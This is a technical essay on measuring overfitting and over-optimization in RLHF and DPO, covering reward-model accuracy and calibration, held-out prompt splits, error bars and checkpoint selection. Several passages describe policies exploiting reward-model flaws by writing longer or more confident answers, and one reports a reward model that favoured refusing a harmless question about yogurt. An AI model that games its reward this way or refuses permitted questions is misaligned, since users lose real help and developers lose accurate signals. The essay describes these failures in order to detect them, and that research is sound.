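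The penalty weakens quickly as β shrinks or raters approach full agreement. If a fraction p of raters prefer w, the loss for that pair is lowest when the ratio π(w) / π(l) has grown by a factor of (p / (1 − p)) to the power 1/β. For p = 0.8, the factor is 4 when β = 1 and 4¹⁰, or about a million, when β = 0.1. As p approaches 1, the factor goes to infinity for any β. In small samples, raters are often unanimous even when the wider population is not. Three raters who each prefer w with a probability of 80% will all pick it 51% of the time. If a pair has only one comparison, as many do, the data are always unanimous.

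RLHF has the same weakness in principle, as Zhu and colleagues' example of a single comparison showed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. The underfit reward model protects the policy from overfitting, and DPO lacks this protection because it does not train a separate reward model.

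Their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), targets a finite difference instead. Suppose there are only two responses, the initial policy produces them equally often, and raters always prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the optimal IPO policy produces the first response 148 times as often as the second, and a larger β lowers this ratio. However, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO's divergence from the initial policy can be unbounded when the data cover only some of the possible responses, because fixing the ratio between two responses does not determine the probability of a third.

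*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of this for DPO. Response 1 wins one comparison with response 2 and loses another. If the initial policy writes both equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also writes both equally often. It could write each half the time, or it could write each 0.5% of the time and write a third response, which nobody has judged, the other 99% of the time.

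In their main experiments, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the initial one, much as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. The smallest model began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

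With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data. Memorisation of repeated examples, the most familiar explanation, can't account for the decline that followed, because every pair is new to the policy during a first pass. The loss on new pairs may well have been falling while the summaries got worse.

Later work supports the idea that too little data is only part of the problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses in which DPO fails even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. The policy becomes less likely to write a better response and more likely to write a worse one. This happens because the policy can't represent the true rewards, so DPO fits an approximation that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If one particular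 pair dominates, DPO learns the right behaviour.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with newer and larger models, though it happened more slowly. On a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate against the initial model rose for the first few passes and then dropped considerably. Stopping after one pass would therefore have been too late for many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs and too early for some of these.

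Barla and colleagues propose training several policies on separate parts of the data and favouring responses to which all of them assign high probability. If one policy assigns a response high probability only because of an accident in its part of the data, the others should not. With two or three policies, the win rate rose and then stayed level. With more, it fell for two of the models because each policy had less data. The method reduces errors that differ between samples, so a bias present in all the comparisons should remain.

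### How much information a score carries

DPO uses every comparison directly, while RLHF first compresses the comparisons into a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that this step can only lose information, which makes it odd that the strongest results come from RLHF. Reinforcement learning also seems wasteful because it gives each response only one score.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates how much information these scores can provide. In supervised learning, every token of a demonstration provides information, so longer texts provide more. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a response provides at most one bit, however long it is. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each, which comes to at most about 320,000 bits. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's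 weights and trains a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. The smallest standard adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model it used has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. The company predicted that such an adapter would be large enough, and the adapter learned as well as a model with all its weights in training.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Accuracy on separate problems rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper also lists a score of 88%, taken from earlier work, for the same model before this training. The paper acknowledges that Qwen models may also have seen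 similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed more trainable parameters.

One bit is an upper limit, which a response reaches only if the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. The blog post *bits per sample* adds that long responses also take more computation, so reinforcement learning gets fewer samples per unit of computation as well as fewer bits per sample. For tasks that take a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information at less than one bit per million tokens, and cautions that this is a ceiling.

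The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) quotes two objections. Susan Zhang points out that the limit comes from giving one binary reward to the whole response, and that rewards for intermediate steps would provide more information. A reward model's score is a real number, so it can carry more than one bit, but the amount still doesn't grow with the length of the response. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a rare success should count for more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success provides about 20 bits, and a one-in-ten success about 3.3. Both his point and the low averages above are correct, because the policy would need about a million attempts to get those 20 bits.

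Getting only one score per response limits what a policy can memorise, but the policy can still overfit. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger tested this limit with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. In theory, a supervised learner, which is given the number, needs only a few examples however large N is, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number of attempts proportional to N. The blogger reports that the results matched this prediction. For N = 1,000, the first guess provides about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 10 bits for the number itself.

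But memorising the answers to a small set of prompts may take very little information. Suppose a policy is trained on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about arbitrary facts that it has no way to work out. It answers each question once, after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and receives a score for whether the answer is right. This score provides only one bit per 1,000 tokens, but that is enough to determine every answer. The policy could then score 100% on the training prompts and 50% on new ones, a prompt gap of 50 points. The mathematics experiment above supplied up to 32 bits for each problem, and the adapter could store all of them, including any that reflected lucky guesses. Overfitting therefore depends on the number of bits per prompt and how many the model can store, not on the number of bits per token.

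The 13-parameter result fits this account. Three passes over 7,500 problems, with four responses to each problem per pass, could have supplied up to 90,000 bits of reward, but the update has only 208 bits, which is less than one per problem. Most of what the model learned must have been useful across many problems, such as a habit of reasoning for longer or presenting the answer in the expected form.

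This is reassuring only about the prompt gap. A reward model can also have the same flaw across many prompts, such as favoring answers that are longer or sound confident. Learning to write such answers may take very little information, so a tiny update could probably teach the model to exploit the flaw as easily as it improved the model's mathematics.

Two replies from 2026 explain how reinforcement learning can work with so few bits. Morris and colleagues argue that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a supervised learner has to store them all. With scores, the features that affect the reward are correlated with it, and as the policy writes more responses, their effects add up while those of irrelevant features average out. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly argues that pretraining supplies many bits about predicting the next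 token, which nobody cares about for its own sake, whereas reinforcement learning supplies a few bits about success at the task. Those few bits are enough because the pretrained model is already close to succeeding, though they would not be enough to teach it a language.

The post explicitly assumes a perfect reward, which RLHF does not have. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the effect of confidence also adds up as the policy writes more responses. Writing more responses averages out the noise in the policy's choices but not the reward model's errors.

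With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a policy gradient update on fresh responses is the same as a supervised update on the successful ones, up to a scaling factor. The post says that reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses because predicting every token adds noise, but any advantage must come from something else, such as the negative updates that a baseline produces or how often the policy writes new responses. The comparison in the 13-parameter experiment is also limited, because the supervised models learned from solutions they hadn't written. Morris and colleagues say that results may differ for models trained on their own outputs.

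### Why token-level loss misleads

The usual test for overfitting in a language model is the loss on held-out text, which is the average of −ln π(token) over the tokens of responses that someone else wrote. In RLHF, this loss can get worse while the model's own responses get better. The reward model scores and human ratings of InstructGPT's supervised models kept improving long after the loss indicated overfitting.

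One reason is that the loss counts every token equally, while the quality of a response may depend on very few of them. Suppose a demonstration has 200 tokens and only one determines whether the answer is correct. Training raises the probability of that token from 50% to 90% and lowers the probability of each of the other 199 by 1%, because the policy's wording has shifted slightly. The decisive token reduces the total loss by 0.59 nats, and the others increase it by 2.0. The validation loss goes up even though the policy is right far more often.

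The loss also penalises a policy for settling on one good response when there are several. Suppose two responses are equally good and each makes up half of the withheld demonstrations. A policy that writes both equally often has an average loss of 0.69 nats per response. A policy that writes the first one 99% of the time has a loss of 2.31, even though its responses are just as good. Repeated passes through a small set of demonstrations tend to produce this overconfidence. It is overfitting if the goal is to predict what a person would write, but it may do no harm if the goal is to write something people like.

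Reinforcement learning makes both effects stronger because it rewards the policy for concentrating on high-scoring responses and doesn't train it to match any reference text. Its own training loss can't be used to judge the responses instead. In the group-relative method, the differences from the mean score add up to zero, so the loss on a fresh group of responses is about zero, apart from any KL penalty, however good the responses are.

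DPO's loss can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy's responses. It compares two whole responses, but both come from the dataset, and the policy may write neither. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the accuracy on preference pairs. The probability of the preferred responses fell during training, even while the summaries were getting better. When Barla and colleagues stopped DPO at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, they found that a different checkpoint had the best responses.

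## Planning the held-out prompts, comparisons and raters

Because the training losses are poor guides, a developer needs separate material to measure the three gaps. The developer has to reserve most of it before training starts, because nobody can reliably make a trained model forget a prompt or comparison.

| Material | Use | Models that must not train on it |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the comparisons | Train the first reward model | Second reward model |
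| Second half of the comparisons | Train the second reward model | Policy and first reward model |
| Policy prompts | Reinforcement learning; I₁ | Both reward models |
| Selection prompts | Choose settings and a checkpoint | All three |
| Final prompts | I₂, I₃ and I₄ for the chosen checkpoint | All three |

Ideally, no prompt appears in more than one row, and all the prompts are random draws from one pool. If the new prompts came from a different source, the prompt gap would partly measure the difference between the sources. Raters can't judge the policy's responses until the policy has generated them, so the developer reserves money and raters for those judgments.

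Published splits vary. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) used 20% of a public dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) used 80% of about 41,000 comparisons for the reward model and the rest for the policy, with a separate test set of 1,329. Its results on the training and test sets were nearly identical, so the prompt gap was probably small. Neither split reserves data for a second reward model, though the 2025 experiments had less need of one because a ground-truth reward model supplied all the preferences.

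### Leaks between the sets

Bai and colleagues took 137,000 policy prompts from the same comparisons they had used to train the reward model. They added 369,000 prompts that a language model wrote after seeing about ten human queries at a time.

Sharing prompts in this way saves data but makes the prompt gap harder to interpret. Suppose a careless rater preferred the answer that attributes the sky's colour to the sea, and the reward model memorised that choice. A policy that trains on the same question can earn a high score there by mentioning the sea, but it loses this advantage on new questions. The reward model's memorisation causes this drop, though it looks as if the policy had memorised its prompts. If the held-out prompts also come from the reward model's training set, the memorised errors raise scores on both the training and held-out prompts, and the gap looks too small.

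Data can also leak between the two halves of the comparisons. OpenAI had up to 36 pairs per prompt, and Bai and colleagues had about four comparisons per conversation. If the developer shuffles individual pairs before dividing them, many prompts will end up in both halves, and the two reward models will share errors that they wouldn't share if their samples were independent. Part of the reward-sample gap will then be counted in the shared-error gap. Dividing the data by prompt or by conversation avoids this.

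Near-duplicates are harder to catch. *FBS* (2026), a paper on a modified language model architecture, compared 10,000 policy prompts with the evaluation prompts and found no exact matches, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters. This check would still have missed a pair such as "Why is the sky blue?" and "What makes the sky look blue?" *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains a judge to score agents that operate computers, is stricter and shares no task goal between the judge's training data and the reinforcement learning environments or the benchmarks. For ordinary prompts, a developer can group those that ask for the same thing and assign each group at random to one set.

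### The price of a second reward model

Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Halving the data therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of points whether the developer starts with 100,000 comparisons or 10,000. Giving up a tenth of the data lowers the first reward model's accuracy by about 15% as much as giving up half does.

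However, a second reward model trained on that tenth would have only a ninth as much data as the first, so it might miss real improvements that the first one detects. The developer would then mistake those improvements for overfitting. The reward-sample gap is easiest to interpret when both models have the same amount of data, and Bai and colleagues used equal halves for their test.

If the comparisons are split into equal halves, a policy can probably exploit a reward model trained on one half more easily than one trained on all of them, because more training data helps to reduce over-optimization (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). One compromise is to run the test once with halves and then train the final reward model on all the comparisons. The gap measured in the test probably overestimates the final policy's gap. This compromise requires an extra reinforcement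 learning run and leaves only human judgments as an independent check on the final reward model.

Raters also need to be split between training and evaluation. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of Bai and colleagues' data, so if the data were divided at random, both reward models would learn the same people's preferences. If those people also judged the final policy, the evaluation would not show whether other people disagree with them. Using a separate group of raters for evaluation, as OpenAI did, guards against this.

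### How precisely a gap can be measured

A win rate is an average of ones for wins and zeros for losses. Each prompt has its own underlying win rate, and the luck of which responses the policies happen to write adds noise around it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variance. With n independent prompts and K samples for each,

variance of the average = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n

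More samples average out only the luck within each prompt, while more prompts reduce both parts.

Take a between-prompt variance of 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 30 points in the prompts' win rates, and a within-prompt variance of 0.16. With four samples per prompt, the variance per prompt is 0.09 + 0.16/4 = 0.13. The prompt gap is a difference between averages on two separate sets, so their variances add. With 500 prompts in each set, the 95% margin is

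1.96 × √(0.13/500 + 0.13/500) = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. With 2,000 prompts in each set it is about 2.2 points. (These are cautious figures. The two variances add up to 0.25, which is the most that a win-or-loss score can have.)

The policy in the earlier table had a prompt gap of 4 points. With 500 prompts per set, a developer would have about a 42% chance of finding a statistically significant gap of that size. With 2,000, the chance is about 94%. By Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance requires about 1,270 prompts per set.

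If prompts are free, one sample per prompt is always best. A developer who can afford 2,000 responses per set gets a margin of 4.5 points from 500 prompts with four samples each, but 3.1 points from 2,000 prompts with one sample each. With only 500 prompts, even unlimited sampling can't bring the margin below 3.7 points. But good new prompts may be expensive to collect. If a new prompt costs c times as much as another sample, the most precise use of a fixed budget is

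K = √(c × within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)

In this example, four samples are the right number when a prompt costs nine times as much as a sample.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that treating those on the same passage as related tripled the standard error. Turns from the same conversation are also related, so the developer should group them when calculating the standard error.

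Miller also warns against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most probable responses, so the evaluation measures a different policy from the one users will get. It can also turn noise within prompts into differences between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the between-prompt variance.

The other two gaps take fewer prompts to measure because both judges can score the same responses. If the per-prompt averages from two reward models each have a variance of 0.13, and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a variance of 0.052. With 500 prompts, the margin is then 2.0 points instead of 4.5. Scores can't be paired this way for the prompt gap because its two sets contain different prompts.

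Human judgments are usually the scarcest resource. At a win rate of 62%, one judgment on each of 500 prompts gives a margin of error of 4.3 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,260 prompts. Bai and colleagues describe this kind of test as slow and expensive, which is a reason to save it for a few checkpoints. They also found that their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Even with that much disagreement, if the number of judgments is fixed and prompts are plentiful, collecting one judgment on each of many prompts gives a more precise estimate than collecting several on each of fewer prompts.

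Extra samples are more useful for comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts. A prompt that is easy for one checkpoint is usually easy for the other, so much of the between-prompt variation cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from sampling and from the choice of questions across more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that sampling noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. One example compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the relative size of the two kinds of noise may differ for reward model scores.

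### Errors that a larger test set leaves in place

These margins apply to one trained policy. To claim that a training recipe overfits, the developer has to show that the gap recurs when the recipe is rerun with different random seeds. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that error bars based only on test items are too narrow for such claims, because all the items share one trained checkpoint. Its remedy is to resample the training seeds first and then the items within each seed, though with only three seeds the intervals are approximate.

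In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed to compare two methods. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, as it was in Verma's runs, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% probability takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100 of each. Few developers can do that many runs, so developers can usually make claims about a particular policy but not about the method that produced it.

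Unequal sampling budgets cause another error. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, giving it eight attempts and counting one success as enough raises its score to 83% without any training. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran published models under standard conditions and concluded that several well-known gains shrink substantially or disappear once the budgets, prompts and dataset versions match. On a 2024 mathematics contest, two models' published scores differed from the rerun scores by 6 and 8 points. The number of attempts may not explain all of this difference, since some of the published scores also used different metrics or settings. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the number of samples, the length limit and the decoding settings in advance, and using the same ones for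 the initial policy.

When another language model acts as the judge, its errors can be as large as the effect under study. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of the options, the placement of the instructions or the random seed can shift results by as much as the reported gains. Adding prompts doesn't help if the judge consistently favours one kind of response. Tu and colleagues recommend varying the judge's prompt and format, and reporting how far different judges agree. It also makes sense to have human raters score some of the responses that the judge has already scored.

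Verma had not been able to reconcile two evaluations of the same search agent, which averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, each with 500 questions per dataset. The margin of error for a single dataset of that size is only 4.4 points, so the evaluation procedure had probably changed in some way.

### Choosing a checkpoint and reusing the prompts

Held-out prompts lose some of their value when the developer uses the results to make choices, even if no model trains on them. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, which takes 1,300 prompts with four samples each under the variances above. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, luck will have raised that score by about 1.9 points on average, because the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. A prompt gap of 4 points would then appear to be about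 2.

Errors shared by all the checkpoints, such as those from an unusually easy set of prompts, don't contribute to this bias because they raise every score equally. Real differences in quality between the checkpoints reduce the bias. If the checkpoints' true scores also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives an average overstatement of 1.3 points.

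Hu and Tang studied models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. With 16 items in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops make many more choices than a developer picking one checkpoint from a run, so the gap may not be the same size for checkpoint selection. Verma saw a similar drop in reinforcement learning, where a checkpoint scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. A single score from 36 questions has a margin of error of 16 points, so chance alone could explain the drop.

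The remedy is to keep a final set of prompts out of every choice and score it only once, after choosing the checkpoint. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 untouched items were enough to remove the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so the final set also has to be large enough to measure the gap in question. If the developer adjusts the training after seeing the result, the set becomes another selection set.

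Some reuse of test items is defensible. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of test items in two. They use one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the weighted choice, then average the results over all the splits. Every item can therefore be used for both weighting and scoring, but never within the same split. The resulting confidence interval describes the selection procedure, which gives some weight to every candidate, not the single checkpoint the developer finally releases.

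*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) identifies a case in which developers can reuse even the original selection set. A developer has picked the highest-scoring model and wants to know whether a later update is better. The old model's score is inflated on that set, which makes improvement harder to show and keeps false findings of improvement within the intended rate. The proof requires independent items with right-or-wrong scores, and the developer must have chosen the possible updates without using the set. The protection doesn't cover false findings of harm, because the same inflated score can make a harmless update look worse than the old model.

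## Checking the reward model before training the policy

A developer can test a reward model for overfitting by comparing its performance on the training data with its performance on new comparisons. If the developer splits the comparisons into two halves and trains a reward model on each, each half can serve as the test set for the model trained on the other. The developer needs to tune settings such as the number of passes through the data on a separate slice of each model's own half, because tuning them on the other half would make the two reward models less independent.

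### Accuracy and calibration

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response the rater picked gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine because raters disagree. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their rate of agreement were the same on every pair, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match 73% of the time.

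OpenAI also split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, which could be close to the limit or more than ten points below it. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, so only a small part of it depended on whose choices were in the training data.

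Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose raters pick A over B 73% of the time, and the reward model scores A 1.0 higher than B, which correctly predicts that rate. If more training widens the gap to 4.0, accuracy on such pairs stays at 73%, but the average loss rises from 0.58 to 1.09. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of only 0.69. The held-out loss can therefore show overfitting that doesn't appear in the accuracy.

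*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking calibration as well as accuracy. The developer groups the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares the predictions in each group with the raters' choices. Where the reward model predicts 80%, raters should pick the favoured response about 80% of the time. Overconfidence matters in reinforcement learning because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Algorithms that divide rewards by their standard deviation across responses to the same prompt cancel this effect. Converting rewards to win rates, as in the second section, also requires calibrated probabilities.

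A related problem arises when several responses are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push the policy harder from "green" to "red" than from a wrong answer to a right one.

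### Why early reward models overfitted in one pass

The overfitting that OpenAI saw in 2022 came from the way it collected comparisons. When a contractor ranked nine responses to a prompt, each response appeared in eight of the 36 pairs. If the developer shuffles the pairs, a single pass through the data updates the model on the same response eight separate times. The pairs also overlap, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The model can therefore reduce its loss on later pairs by memorising responses from earlier ones.

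OpenAI's solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into one update and average their losses. Each response then affects only one update per pass, before the model can memorise it. The model also processes each response once instead of eight times. Lambert adds that averaging keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

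Grouping made one pass safe, but the validation loss still rose quickly with further passes. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early works. They prove that if all scores start equal, the differences between them after one gradient step are proportional to the differences in net wins (wins minus losses). In their example from the second section, raters compared response 1 with response 2 a thousand times and with response 3 only once. Suppose response 1 wins 731 of the thousand comparisons and loses the single one. The net wins are then 461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and 1 for response 3. After one step, response 1 correctly has the highest score, whereas training to convergence would put response 3 infinitely far ahead.

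Early stopping has a cost, because the scores may still be far from their correct values. In this example, response 2 ends up far below response 3, although their true rewards are equal. Zhu and colleagues' method, iterative data smoothing, is meant to allow longer training. A label of 1 means that the rater picked the first response in the pair, and 0 the second. After each pass, the method updates every label:

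new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × predicted probability

Zhu and colleagues used w = 0.7 in their language model experiments. For the single comparison, the reward model's prediction is still close to 50% after the first pass, so the label drops from 1 to about 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.51, before the model can fit the accidental result. For the thousand comparisons, the model soon predicts 73%. The individual labels then move towards 0.73, but their average stays the same, so response 1 keeps its lead over response 2.

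To test the method, Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's comparisons with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, then trained smaller reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while smoothing kept reducing the test loss. A policy trained against an ordinary reward model over-optimized within a few thousand steps, but the policy's true reward kept rising when the reward model was trained with smoothing. The simulated raters made random errors, which smoothing should remove. Smoothing would probably preserve a bias shared by real raters, because the new labels come from the reward model's own predictions.

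### Epochs and label noise in recent practice

One pass over the training data, or epoch, is still a common choice, but it is no longer a firm rule. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs. For eight of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, the best reward model had trained for two epochs. This shows that a second epoch need not do harm, but not that two epochs are better on average, since the best models also had the best learning rates and random seeds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one epoch when training all of a model's weights and two when training a small LoRA adapter.

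In contrast, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) got the best results from a single epoch when they trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 pairs for *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's recipe for training reasoning models. A developer can choose the number of epochs for a particular dataset by saving checkpoints and comparing their held-out losses.

A reward model can memorise incorrect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds them throughout public preference datasets, whatever the source of the annotations. However, random errors seem to reduce accuracy surprisingly little. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half of the training labels arbitrary lowered average accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84% to 76%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that adding comparisons improved results in much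 the same way when noise had changed a third of 300,000 labels, though noisy data probably requires more comparisons.

Random label errors shrink the preferred response's lead in reward over the other response, but they don't change which one ranks higher. If 80% of raters prefer A and a random 30% of the labels are then reversed, A still wins 62% of the time, but its correct lead falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, observed this in reward models trained on Anthropic's data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the held-out accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by only 0.9 points. Its average lead halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Wu treats the shrinkage as damage that can't be seen in accuracy, but some of it is expected, because a calibrated model should give smaller leads when its labels are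 less reliable.

Errors concentrated on close calls may be more harmful. The average lead almost disappeared when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, but most of it remained when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest. This matters because real raters disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Still, reversing every close call is an extreme test, since confused raters would get many of them right by chance.

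### Underfitting and surface features

An underfit reward model does badly on both the training comparisons and new ones. If both accuracies are near 50%, the model may be too small, or it may need more training or better data. Malik and colleagues got worse results when they used a subset of either of their datasets, and better results when they combined the two. The starting model also made a difference. With the same data, reward models built on the base 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 64.9 on the team's benchmark, while those built on its instruction-tuned version averaged 72.8. Moving to the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model raised the average by only another 3.3 points.

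Underfitting is harder to spot when a surface feature lifts accuracy well above chance. If raters pick the longer response in 60% of pairs, a reward model that only counts words will be 60% accurate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average loss over all the data, so a model may reward detail or politeness on prompts where they are irrelevant. Noisy labels can make a model rely more on surface features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were swapped.

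To detect a reward model that simply favors longer responses, the developer can calculate accuracy separately for the pairs in which raters picked the shorter response. Such a model would get all of these wrong. The same check works for other features, such as a confident tone or a refusal. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A test set made up mostly of harmful requests would hide this flaw, because refusing is usually the right response to those requests.

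Wang and colleagues compared reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all built on Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 92.0% to 95.2%, but the smaller models' scores depended more on style and less on overall quality. When they trained the same policy against each reward model, the policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model raised its scores by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest reward model also produced the best policy, after an adjustment for style, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

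The training data can also make surface features less useful. Wang and colleagues added pairs in which the good response came from a weaker language model and the bad one came from a stronger model that had been given a slightly different question. A reward model can't get these pairs right by recognising the stronger model's style.

### The limits of held-out accuracy

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training comparisons, but the policy will move towards responses that neither set contains. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw, and the reward model scores flawed responses above all others. About 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the flaw can lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1000 sampling would select a flawed response 63% of the time.

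Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, looked for this problem in models trained on questions from Stack Exchange. Their reward model did well on the test splits of several datasets, including one that paired the reinforcement learning prompts with reference responses. They then generated responses to 1,000 of those prompts with two policies and asked people to compare them. The reward model's rankings differed from people's on 35% to 40% of the pairs. Removing the prompts that led to these differences improved the trained policy.

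Unfamiliar responses explain only part of the disagreement. Two policies may write responses of similar quality, which are harder to compare than a reference response and a clearly worse one, and people often disagree about such pairs too. In a fairer test, several people would judge each pair, and the developer would compare how often the reward model agrees with them to how often they agree with each other. The developer can run this test before reinforcement learning by using best-of-n responses from the initial policy, because selecting responses with the reward model already favours what it overrates.

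Malik and colleagues measured how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness. Across 113 reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling on seven other tests. They also trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models, and there accuracy was useful mainly for identifying the bad ones. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Even a high-scoring reward model gave much worse results when it was built on a different fine-tuned version of Llama from the policy, or when its training prompts differed from the policy's.

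Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless to policy gradient training and others help it. Its alternative measures, which give more weight to harmful errors, usually predict the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps to score long answers to factual questions, then used them to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. They scored the resulting policies with separate reward models.

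| Quality judged | Training steps | Accuracy of the training reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, so these reward models had not overfitted in the sense of getting worse at ranking new examples. Longer training may instead have changed the size or spread of their scores, which can affect how fast a policy learns.

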